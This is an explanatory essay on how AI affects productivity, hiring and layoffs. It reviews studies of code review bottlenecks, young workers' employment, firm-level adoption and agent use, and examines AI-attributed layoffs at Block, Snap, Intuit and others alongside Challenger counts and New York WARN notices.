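In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service for tracking the work of engineering teams. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before they go into the product. The number of tasks and larger projects that teams completed rose only slightly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also used a statistical model to check whether the tasks had become bigger or harder, and found no sign that they had.

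They trace the loss to code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In a simple queueing model, a small increase in code can cause long delays. If a team can review ten changes a day and receives eight a day at random times, each change takes half a day on average, including the wait, or 1/(10 − 8). If 9.5 arrive per day, the average is two days, so 19% more code makes each change take four times as long. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that reviewers miss some of the errors in AI drafts, which come back later as extra work. AI then shortens the average task but makes very long delays more common.

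One software firm shows what can happen when conditions are nearly ideal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers at the firm, which put no limits on their AI budgets. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as before.

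He and colleagues estimate that each developer's own use of AI accounts for a smaller increase, to 1.46 times as many pull requests. They compared how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how their coworkers' output changed in the same months. The rest of the rise reached everyone at once, and some of it may be due to better models or automated reviewers. The true effect of AI on pull requests is therefore probably between the two figures.

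The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in code from before 2022. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. A pull request is an intermediate step, and nobody measured what the extra ones were worth to the company's customers.

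The three studies' estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Chen and Stratton average over everyone in a firm that bought the tools, including people who hardly used them, while He and colleagues compare individual developers before and after they started using AI, at an unusually enthusiastic company. In all three, the increase is largest at the stage where AI does the work. Consistent with this, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no meaningful productivity gain among large American companies that adopted AI, and suggests that bottlenecks elsewhere in the firm are one reason.

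### Will AI take over the other steps too?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the bottlenecks will remain even as AI gets much better. They divide knowledge work into three layers: deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering the result. In software, deciding means working out what to build and specifying it, while delivering means testing the product, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. Both require people who understand the code and the business deeply. AI has reduced the time spent on execution, so making execution instant and perfect would change little.

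They make a separate argument for each of the outer layers. Once AI can make a certain decision well, every competitor can use it for that decision. It no longer gives any firm an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions. There will always be harder ones because software keeps getting more complex. On delivery, AI is so unreliable today that a team would risk its existence by shipping critical code it didn't understand. Even if AI became reliable, society could keep people accountable through law, policy and shared norms. They expect engineers to end up like crane operators, who control the machine that does the lifting.

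The experience of He and colleagues' company casts some doubt on this. Review belongs to the delivery layer, and within a year the company had handed much of it to AI, mainly because code was piling up and it was short of reviewers. The share of pull requests checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterward, which is reassuring about obvious failures but would not reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

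The argument about decisions also assumes that people will always be better than AI at some of them. If AI became better at all of them, a firm that insisted on human decisions would lose to one that let AI decide. Some evidence suggests this is far off. As the previous section described, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful, and designing an evaluation mostly means deciding what to measure.

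Accountability is a better reason to expect people to stay involved, but it doesn't determine how many are needed. One engineer could answer for software that used to take a team of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that she has to understand the software to answer for it, and that ten times as much software takes much longer to understand. So the disagreement is largely about whether the amount people have to understand grows with the amount of code. Demirer and colleagues leave the question open, and think much depends on whether future AI writes code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages.

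O'Reilly quotes Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, as saying in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down anymore, but verification, code review and security do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms will keep needing engineers however good AI becomes at writing code. Even if they are wrong, hiring may hold up until AI can do most of the remaining steps.

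### Why staffing lags behind capability

Firms that could do the same work with fewer people often wait before cutting staff, because dismissing employees means paying severance and hurts the morale of those who stay. The firm also loses know-how it needs to use AI well, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and it may have to hire people back if AI performs worse than expected.

Waiting also has a value of its own when managers are unsure what AI can do. Take an engineer whose work is worth $300,000 a year to a firm that pays her $200,000. Her manager thinks there is a chance c that AI can do all of her work, and will know for certain in a year. Severance costs $50,000, and recruiting and training a replacement costs $100,000. Leave out the price of the AI. In thousands of dollars, the firm can expect:

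- 300c − 100(1 − c) − 50 if it dismisses her now, because it gets the work done only if AI can do it, and otherwise has to hire someone next year;
- 100 − 50c if it keeps her for the year, because she earns the firm 100 and it pays severance later only if AI turns out to be good enough.

Dismissing her is the better choice only if c is above 56%. If severance and rehiring cost nothing, it would be better above 33%.

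Now suppose she quits. If the manager leaves the post empty for a year, the firm's expected gain is 300c − 100(1 − c). If he fills it, recruiting and training costs cancel out the first year's gain, and the firm may have to pay severance later, so its expected gain is −50c. Leaving the post empty is better when c is above 22%. A manager who puts c at 40% would therefore not replace people who leave, but would not dismiss anyone either.

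This matches what Raymond and Dillon found at 5,414 large firms that used GitHub. They estimate that adopting GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, cut a firm's hiring of technical workers by 29% after a year, from roughly 55 per quarter to 39. They detected no effect on departures or on the total number of technical staff. The average firm in the sample had 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires per quarter was about 0.2% of its workforce, too small a change to notice from headcount alone.

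A firm that shrinks only by not replacing people who leave shrinks slowly. If 10% of its engineers leave each year and it hires nobody, it takes more than three years to reach the 29% cut that the employment formula gives for doubled productivity and an elasticity of 0.5. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double about eleven times in that time. The firm's headcount would then reflect what AI could do several generations of models earlier.

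Some firms also have to reorganize before AI helps them. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021, before the current generation of AI. Factories that adopted AI for industrial uses, especially older businesses, became less productive and less profitable at first and gained only later. They also shed workers while their productivity was falling, so the job cuts were not a sign that AI was already making them more productive.

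## What do employment records show where AI is used most?

If firms respond to AI mainly by leaving posts empty, total employment will hardly change at first, and the people affected will be those looking for their first job. Economists have searched for this effect in payrolls, tax records, online résumés and job advertisements. Most studies find that employers have slowed hiring of young people for jobs where AI is useful, but economists disagree about how much of the slowdown AI caused.

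### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into fifths by exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do. Their main scores come from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, which used GPT-4 to rate the tasks in each occupation.

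Total employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of mass job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other occupations (1 − 0.89/1.10). Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations, employment grew about 10%.

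The 19% replaces two earlier headline figures for the relative decline, 13% in the first version of the study, from August 2025, and 16% in a later version with data through September 2025. Both came from regressions that removed each firm's overall ups and downs, so that a firm in general trouble would not look like one replacing people with AI. The new figure is a plain comparison without that adjustment. By the same measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so the gap has kept growing. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) also gives a reason for caution about the old method. After the economists improved their data processing, the firm-adjusted estimates still pointed the same way but depended more on how the regression was set up. The plain comparison is less sensitive to such choices, but it is worse at separating the effect of AI from everything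 else that happened to these firms.

An early objection, from Iscenko and Millet (2026), was that almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, and few firms could have reorganized around it so fast. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly conceded the point in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. With the firm-level adjustment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they think other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier drop. They doubt that rising interest rates are the main factor, because the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than jobs such as construction.

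Differences in education are harder to account for. Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, employment growth for the youngest workers differs by about 18 percentage points. The difference falls to 9 points when the regression controls for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When it also controls for interest rates and remote work, the difference is 8 points with a standard error of almost 6, so the data no longer rule out zero. It isn't clear which number is right. Controlling for education makes sense if the market for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, and if that is why graduates are struggling, the control removes a real effect.

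Some details in the employment records fit AI better than explanations such as interest rates or remote work, which would not obviously produce the same pattern. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to Claude and whether they delegate those tasks or work on them with the model. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each additional standard deviation of delegated use. Collaborative use had no such association for them, and it was associated with slightly higher employment for workers over 40.

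Other American data show a similar decline, though the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found in the Census Bureau's hiring records that hires of early-career workers in exposed industries dropped abruptly around ChatGPT's release. This finding has the same timing problem as the ADP study, since a drop that sudden is hard to attribute to a chatbot that few firms were using yet.

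Tucker estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes more of young people's trouble to the general fall in job openings than to demand for AI-related jobs. Young workers in these occupations also fell behind around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI. The gap is well documented, but AI's share of it is uncertain. AI is a more plausible explanation for the widening since 2024 than for the rest of the gap.

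### Did the firms that adopted AI cut back?

An exposure score describes an occupation, so it doesn't show whether a particular firm uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations that include software developers, accountants and teachers. Because every Dane has an official identification number, they could link the answers to monthly government records of pay, hours and jobs. They then compared how these outcomes changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who used chatbots and those who did not, and for workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not.

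Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9% where the employer encouraged use, but the gap was just as large before chatbots existed. After ChatGPT's release, the two groups' pay and hours moved together closely enough to rule out an average effect above 2% in either direction. Daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day did no better. In an earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average time saving of only 3%. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these tasks were new ones that AI had created, such as teachers checking homework for AI-written text.

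Early-career jobs also declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not lose more of them than others did. The estimates rule out a drop of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of staff. Even if all the workplaces that encouraged chatbots, 43% of the total, had a drop that large, it would come to 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the national decline of about 0.6 points.

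The study cannot show what would have happened if chatbots did not exist. If every employer had slowed hiring in expectation of AI, workplaces that used it and workplaces that didn't would look alike. The records also stop in December 2024, when most people who used AI were still typing questions into a chat window.

A finding of "no effect" may also rule out less than it seems to. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, start from surveys in which American workers spent 4% to 6% of their working hours using AI and saved 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into a job cut, employment would have fallen by about 0.36% for each percentage point of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen re-estimated a well-known comparison by Yale's Budget Lab of more and less exposed occupations, which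 had found no clear decline. The result rules out only falls larger than 0.39%, so employers could have turned all the saved time into job cuts. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to exposure, and Meng and Chen chose some of its settings after seeing the results, but the general point holds whenever people use a tool for a small part of the day.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) reaches a different answer from the Danish study. The paper uses résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. These firms were 3.7% of the total but had about 16% of the jobs.

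From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel paths at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the rest, while senior employment kept growing as before. Adopters did not dismiss more juniors, and juniors left them less often than they left other firms. Junior employment fell because adopters cut hiring by much more than departures declined. ProMarket reports the same pattern in Sweden, though Swedish law makes it hard to dismiss existing employees, so employers there had fewer alternatives to cutting hiring.

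The American decline also began early, at the start of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms had stopped hiring juniors for work they expected AI to take over soon, but were not yet replacing juniors with AI. They can't test this with their data. If they are right, the decline reflects managers' forecasts and could reverse if those forecasts prove too optimistic.

The Danish and American results can both be true. Advertising for a specialist to rebuild the firm's processes is a much bigger commitment than telling employees they may use a chatbot. But a firm with plans that big probably has other plans too, and nobody assigned the firms to the two groups at random.

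### Do firms that spend more on AI hire more?

Payment records show what a firm bought, unlike surveys and job advertisements. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked spending data from Ramp to workforce data from Revelio Labs. Ramp sells corporate cards, bill payment and expense management software, and Revelio Labs compiles its data from online professional profiles. The sample covers 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026.

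A firm becomes an adopter in the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 a month on AI, and it remains one from then on. The threshold excludes an employee who tries a tool once. Each adopter's AI spending intensity, which is what it pays for AI per employee, is

(AI spending in the first three months) ÷ (3 × headcount in the month before adoption).

In the first two years after adoption, headcount at high-intensity adopters (the top third) was 10.2% higher than at the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. Low-intensity adopters (the other two thirds) had no detectable change.

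Kharazian and colleagues compare each firm that adopted AI with firms in the same intensity group and sector that adopted later, during the months before those firms adopted. Later adopters are a much better comparison than firms that never bought AI, because they are more similar to early adopters. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing than firms that never bought AI, so comparing the two would make AI appear responsible for growth that was coming anyway.

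Comparing earlier adopters with later ones doesn't rule out the possibility that growth leads to AI purchases. Suppose two software startups each have 50 employees. One raises money from investors in January 2024, buys AI tools for everyone and starts hiring. The other does the same in July 2025. In June 2025 the first has 60 employees and the second still has 50, so the comparison would attribute 20% growth to AI even if the tools were useless. Checking the two firms' growth before January 2024 would not reveal the error, because neither grew until it raised money. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* reports that who funded a firm predicts AI adoption better than its sector does, which is some reason to think this happens.

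The intensity measure adds a smaller bias of the same kind, because it divides spending by the firm's headcount from before adoption. If a firm grows from 50 people to 60 as it adopts AI and buys everyone a $25 subscription, its measured intensity is $30 per employee. Without the growth, it would be $25.

The effect is also suspiciously large. High-intensity adopters spent only about $30 per employee a month at first, according to Ramp, though the figure rose later. For a firm of 50, that is $18,000 a year. Five extra employees at $100,000 each would cost $500,000 a year. AI tools could conceivably generate enough business to pay for them, but the firm's other reasons for growing seem more likely to explain most of the extra hiring.

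Ramp also has an interest in the answer, because it makes money from companies that spend money. In its letter about the paper, it advises business owners who have seen no gains from AI to keep trying. That doesn't make the data wrong, and few other researchers can see what firms pay for AI, but the result would be more convincing if someone who doesn't sell spending software confirmed it.

Public companies show the opposite pattern. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) studied the earnings calls of 13,331 listed firms between 2010 and 2025. A language model classified sentences by whether the company was using or investing in AI or merely talking about it, and agreed with human readers on 87% of a test sample. A firm counted as an adopter once its calls described using or investing in AI two quarters in a row. Rice and Guerrini paired 1,296 adopters with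 firms that never adopted AI but were in the same sector and similar in size, profitability and past growth.

After ChatGPT's release, adopters' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than their partners'. Their revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points a year faster, though that estimate is only marginally significant. Before ChatGPT, adopters' revenue per employee had fallen behind and their employment had not clearly changed. Rice and Guerrini read this as a productivity J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms reorganize and then rises. They think AI begins to replace labor in the second phase.

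The evidence for a change in employment is weaker than that reading implies. Adopters' employment growth was already 0.3 points lower before ChatGPT, with a standard error of 0.4, so the figures for the two periods are not clearly different. Managers' statements to investors are also a poor measure of AI use. A company planning to restructure has a reason to mention AI on its investor calls, and its staff numbers would grow more slowly whether or not AI had any effect.

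### What changed when agents arrived?

All of these studies cover long periods when AI mostly meant chatbots. Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running software and using other tools, became common only later. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tracks the change with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. In January 2025, 0.3% of the text OpenRouter processed belonged to responses in which the model called an outside tool, and by September 2026 the share was 76.8%.

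To estimate which companies agents affect, Borri and colleagues look at share prices. For each listed company they fit

r = a + b·F + c·M + error,

where r is the company's weekly return, M is the return of the whole stock market and F is that week's growth in agent use on OpenRouter. If b is high, the company's shares tend to do well, relative to the market, in weeks when agent use jumps. The idea is that investors collectively know something about which companies will gain from agents.

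They compare b with later job advertisements from 1,784 companies. A company whose b is one standard deviation higher posts 2.11% fewer new jobs over the next six months, relative to the growth otherwise expected, and 3.20% fewer over nine months. The gap grew after Anthropic released a much more capable version of Claude Code in September 2025. Companies with a high b before the release had not advertised differently from other companies until then, but their posting growth was 4.73% lower over the following six months. The drop was in junior jobs, with no significant change for senior ones. Advertisements that expected applicants to use AI tools barely declined, and advertised wages did not fall. A similar measure based on general AI use, instead of agents, did not predict job postings once the researchers accounted for agents.

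This is the most recent of the studies, and the fixed release date makes its result more convincing than a plain correlation. But b does not measure whether a company uses agents. Companies with a b one standard deviation higher were only about 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention agents in their official filings. Each b also comes from just 26 weeks of noisy share prices, and the study covers job advertisements rather than hires. The result suggests that companies that investors expected to benefit from agents became less interested in hiring juniors, but it does not show that agents were doing the juniors' work.

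### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies mean different things by AI use and compare different groups:

| Study | Evidence of AI use | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Occupation's exposure score | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall by June 2026 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbots | Workplaces that do and don't | No effect on hours above 2% by December 2024 |
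| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertisement for an AI specialist | Adopters and other firms | Junior jobs down 9% after six quarters |
| Kharazian and colleagues | At least $100 a month for three months | Early and later adopters | Headcount up 10.2% at high spenders |
| Rice and Guerrini | Managers' statements to investors | Adopters and similar firms | Employment growth 0.7 points a year lower |
| Borri and colleagues | Share price moves with agent use | Firms with higher and lower exposure | 2.11% lower growth in job postings over six months |

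Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, which can differ greatly from how people use it. Kharazian and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which 94% of computing and mathematical tasks were theoretically suitable for AI but only 33% showed meaningful use. The scores also vary by index, with one placing computer programmers above 99% of occupations and another above 88%. Data on observed use avoid the gap between potential and actual use, but they have a selection problem because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do already differed from the rest.

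Studies of occupations and studies of firms can also give different answers about the same events. Raymond and Dillon raised the possibility that early adopters grow by taking customers from their rivals. If so, AI would appear to create jobs in a comparison between firms, but could appear to destroy them in a comparison between occupations. If all firms stopped hiring juniors because of what they had read about AI, the occupation would shrink, but a comparison between firms would show no effect. The Danish data fit this second explanation, but they also fit a general slowdown unrelated to AI.

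The studies also mix stocks, such as the number of people employed, with flows, such as the number hired. A firm might have 1,000 employees, 100 of them juniors, and hire 40 juniors a year to replace those who leave or move up. If it hires only 32 one year, its junior hiring falls by 20%, its junior employment by 8%, and its total employment by 0.8%. So the findings that AI has not caused mass job losses and that it has made a first job harder to get don't contradict each other.

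Even so, some of the disagreement is real. Kharazian and colleagues find more entry-level jobs at adopting firms, while Hosseini and Lichtinger find fewer. Both studies use Revelio's worker data, so most of the difference must come from which firms they count as adopters and which firms they compare them with. Startups that buy subscriptions and large companies that recruit AI specialists may be responding differently to AI.

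### What would each result say about capability?

Taken at face value, and assuming AI caused all of each effect, the results imply quite different things about AI. The 19% shortfall for young workers would mean that AI can do a useful part of juniors' work in exposed jobs, mostly work that relies on written-down knowledge. It would not show how large a part, because the same fall in employment can follow from a small productivity gain or a very large one, depending on how strongly sales respond to price.

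The Danish result would mean that chatbots, as people used them up to 2024, brought employers little value. That is believable for tools that saved people 3% of their time, but it is almost no evidence about the agents that came afterward. A reader who cites it in late 2026 as evidence that AI is overrated is using records from before most of the relevant technology was in use.

Ramp's result would mean that AI makes firms more competitive and that they still need people to exploit the advantage. This could happen with a modest tool at a firm with plenty of demand, or with a very powerful tool that still leaves bottlenecks for people to handle. Rice and Guerrini's study is probably a better measure of realized value because it looks at revenue as well as headcount. Its gain in revenue per employee is small and uncertain.

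Payrolls, résumés and job advertisements all show a decline in junior hiring but no harm to senior workers. If AI is the cause, its effect so far has been on tasks that firms would have given to beginners. But managers' beliefs about AI matter most in junior hiring, because leaving a junior post empty costs a firm little for the first year or two. The records would therefore look the same whether managers overrated AI or judged it correctly.

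### Software jobs and the workers' share of income

One would expect the clearest signal in software, where AI does the most work. Here too, the answer depends on which workers one counts. Bessen found that the number of American software developers reached a record in February 2026, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a steep fall in employment among young developers, which they attribute to several causes, including AI.

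Job openings should react sooner than employment, but they are becoming harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. The mix of openings is also changing. In the study of agents, advertisements that didn't ask for AI skills grew about 5% more slowly at more exposed companies, while those that did held up. A count of software openings includes both kinds, so it could stay level even if the jobs being advertised changed a good deal.

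The broadest indicator is the share of national income that goes to workers. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. We would expect a low share like this if AI were replacing labor on a large scale.

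One would expect workers' share of national income to fall even if AI were replacing nobody. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers receive 50. Companies that make chips and run data centers then add 2 to total income and pay only 0.4 of that to their staff. Workers now receive 50.4 out of 102, or 49.4%, though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. The share had also been falling for decades before ChatGPT. The national figure does not show whether the share is falling within the firms and occupations that use AI, which one would need to know to tell whether AI is doing workers' jobs or only enriching its suppliers.

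## Do layoffs blamed on AI show what AI can do?

Firms that adopt AI seem to shrink mostly by hiring less, but layoffs attract more attention, and in 2026 executives often blamed them on AI. A company that lays people off pays severance and loses people who know its work. The reason it gives is weaker evidence than the layoff itself, because it saves the same salaries whether it blames AI, a weak economy or its own bad planning.

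A layoff is good evidence that managers thought the company would do better without the people they laid off. They may have thought so because AI could do the work, because sales were falling, or because there had never been enough work for everyone. AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Outsiders can look for signs of it in facts that the company did not choose to present, such as how fast it had hired before, what its investors were demanding, which jobs it cut, and who does the work now.

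### Block, Snap and Intuit

On February 26, 2026, Block, the financial technology company that owns Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. Its co-founder Jack Dorsey wrote that AI allowed smaller and flatter teams to do more, and pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Block's gross profit for the last quarter of 2025 was $2.87 billion, up 24% from a year earlier.

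But Block had been trying to shrink since before those models existed. It had grown from 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, according to Futurism's *Block Bloat*. In November 2023 it set a cap of 12,000 employees, as The Decoder noted, and then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Its shares had also lost about 40% of their value since the start of 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey’s 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. When a critic brought up the company's bloat, Dorsey acknowledged over-hiring during the pandemic but said Block had since corrected for it.

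Over-hiring explains why Block had so many people to cut, but not why it cut more than 40% of its staff in 2026 after cutting about 8% in early 2024. Better AI may have given Dorsey the confidence to cut much more, and a company can be overstaffed and have useful AI at the same time. But his letter focused more on what he expected AI to do than on work it had already taken over.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* quotes Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on Block's Cash App team, who saw "very limited gains in productivity" from the company's AI. She turned down a 75% raise and quit. Giving up that much money makes her account more credible than an ordinary complaint, although she may have had other reasons to leave a company that had just dismissed nearly half its staff.

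The cut was also cheap enough that Dorsey didn't need to be sure AI could replace 4,000 people for it to be worth trying. Block recorded $495 million in restructuring charges through September 2026 and expects to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting. At that rate, the savings would cover the charges in about seven months. Investors also rewarded the announcement, sending the shares up 15% the next day.

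*Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that Dorsey told investors in August that Block was developing and shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone. Third-quarter gross profit was up 22%, and Block raised its forecast for the year to $12.63 billion. That is about $2.1 million for each of 6,000 employees, which meets Dorsey's target of more than $2 million. But dividing the previous year's annualized final-quarter gross profit by 6,000 people instead of 10,000 already gives $1.9 million, so most of the improvement in profit per employee comes from the smaller headcount.

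Block's customers evidently stayed, so the company didn't need those 4,000 people to keep its revenue growing for nine months. That could be because AI was doing their work, or because the company had been badly overstaffed. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, which Dorsey also co-founded, in 2022, he quickly cut 80% of the staff, and the service kept running without today's AI.

On November 4, Block began cutting jobs again, though Dorsey had argued in February that one large cut was better because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The jobs were in customer operations, risk operations and the group that produces training and other content. The internal notice mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI. Customer operations is one of the areas where AI is most likely to be able to replace people, so Block may not have mentioned AI when it was most plausible as a cause.

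By December, Dorsey was saying he made the February cuts because the chain of command slowed down information, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). This fits his earlier talk of flatter teams, but a company can remove layers of managers without any AI. Block's former head of communications had written that nobody knew whether AI explained the cuts, "not even Block itself". That seems right, and if insiders can't tell, outsiders can't learn much about AI from the size of the layoff.

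Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been campaigning for cost cuts, that Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and that its shares had fallen more than 30% in 2026. They also note that 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division, across many different roles. If AI were replacing programmers, one would expect programming jobs to be cut across the whole company. This is a good test, but those 150 jobs are only about 15% of the total, so applying it fully would require a breakdown of the rest.

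In May, Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced more than 3,000 job cuts, about 17% of its workforce, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and journalists connected the two. The chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many management layers and too many jobs devoted to coordination. He could also have said this whether or not it was true. But he rejected an explanation that had just raised another company's share price by 15%, which makes him somewhat easier to believe.

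Narayanan and Kapoor found the same mismatch in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined. They use these cases to argue that AI will not replace software engineers, but the cases are not enough to support that conclusion. The cases show that large layoffs are weak evidence either way about whether AI can do the work.

### The strongest case for replacement

The most convincing examples are in customer support. The software company Salesforce cut its support workforce by 4,000 as AI took over some of the work, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he needed "less heads". Support work arrives as separate inquiries, so a company can count how many its AI resolves before it dismisses anyone. The cuts were also in the same job the AI was doing. However, Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so Benioff's account is also advertising, and Bloomberg reported that the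 company's explanation had met the same kind of doubts as Block's.

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, also relied on an AI chatbot to cut the cost of customer service, then began recruiting human representatives again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*).

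A company can cut too many staff even if its chatbot works well. Suppose 80 of every 100 inquiries are easy and take a person 8 minutes each, while the other 20 are hard and take 18 minutes each, for a total of 1,000 minutes. A chatbot that resolves all the easy ones removes 80% of the inquiries but only 64% of the work. If a manager then cuts 80% of the staff, those who remain have 200 minutes to handle 360 minutes of hard inquiries. Customers wait longer, the company hires people back, and newspapers report that the AI failed, though the chatbot worked as intended.

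### Why two counts differ a hundredfold

The most widely quoted figure for AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies pay to help dismissed employees find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts that US employers have announced and records the reasons they gave. Employers blamed AI for 87,714 cuts in 2026 through May (Ellison, 2026, *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%. The Rest Saw Nothing*) and 142,393 through November, compared with 54,694 in the first eleven months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

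Under laws known as WARN acts, companies must give advance notice of large layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State's notice form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers that tick it must also name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it.

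| | Challenger's count | New York's notices |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Cuts announced by US employers | Large layoffs in New York State |
| Period | January to November 2026 | March 2025 to late May 2026 |
| Jobs linked to AI or automation | 142,393 | 46 |
| All jobs cut | 692,510 | About 25,000 |
| Share | 21% | 0.2% |

Part of the gap arises because the counts cover different layoffs and different periods. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain that New York requires notice of a mass layoff when it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third or more of a site, so smaller cuts don't appear. AI's share of Challenger's count was also only 4.7% in the first eleven months of 2025. But New York employers linked just 46 of 25,000 job losses to AI, when a 4.7% share would have been about 1,200 and a 21% share more than 5,000.

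Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role when they announce layoffs. Blaming AI may make a company look modern to investors, and it sounds better than admitting to over-hiring or weak sales. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than citing financial trouble. Challenger records the reasons employers give without checking them, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

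Companies have the opposite incentive on a government form, because ticking the box wins no investors and creates an official record that they replaced people with machines. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes the firm's chief executive on the "real reputational risk" of ticking it. Leaving the box empty is also easy to defend. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause.

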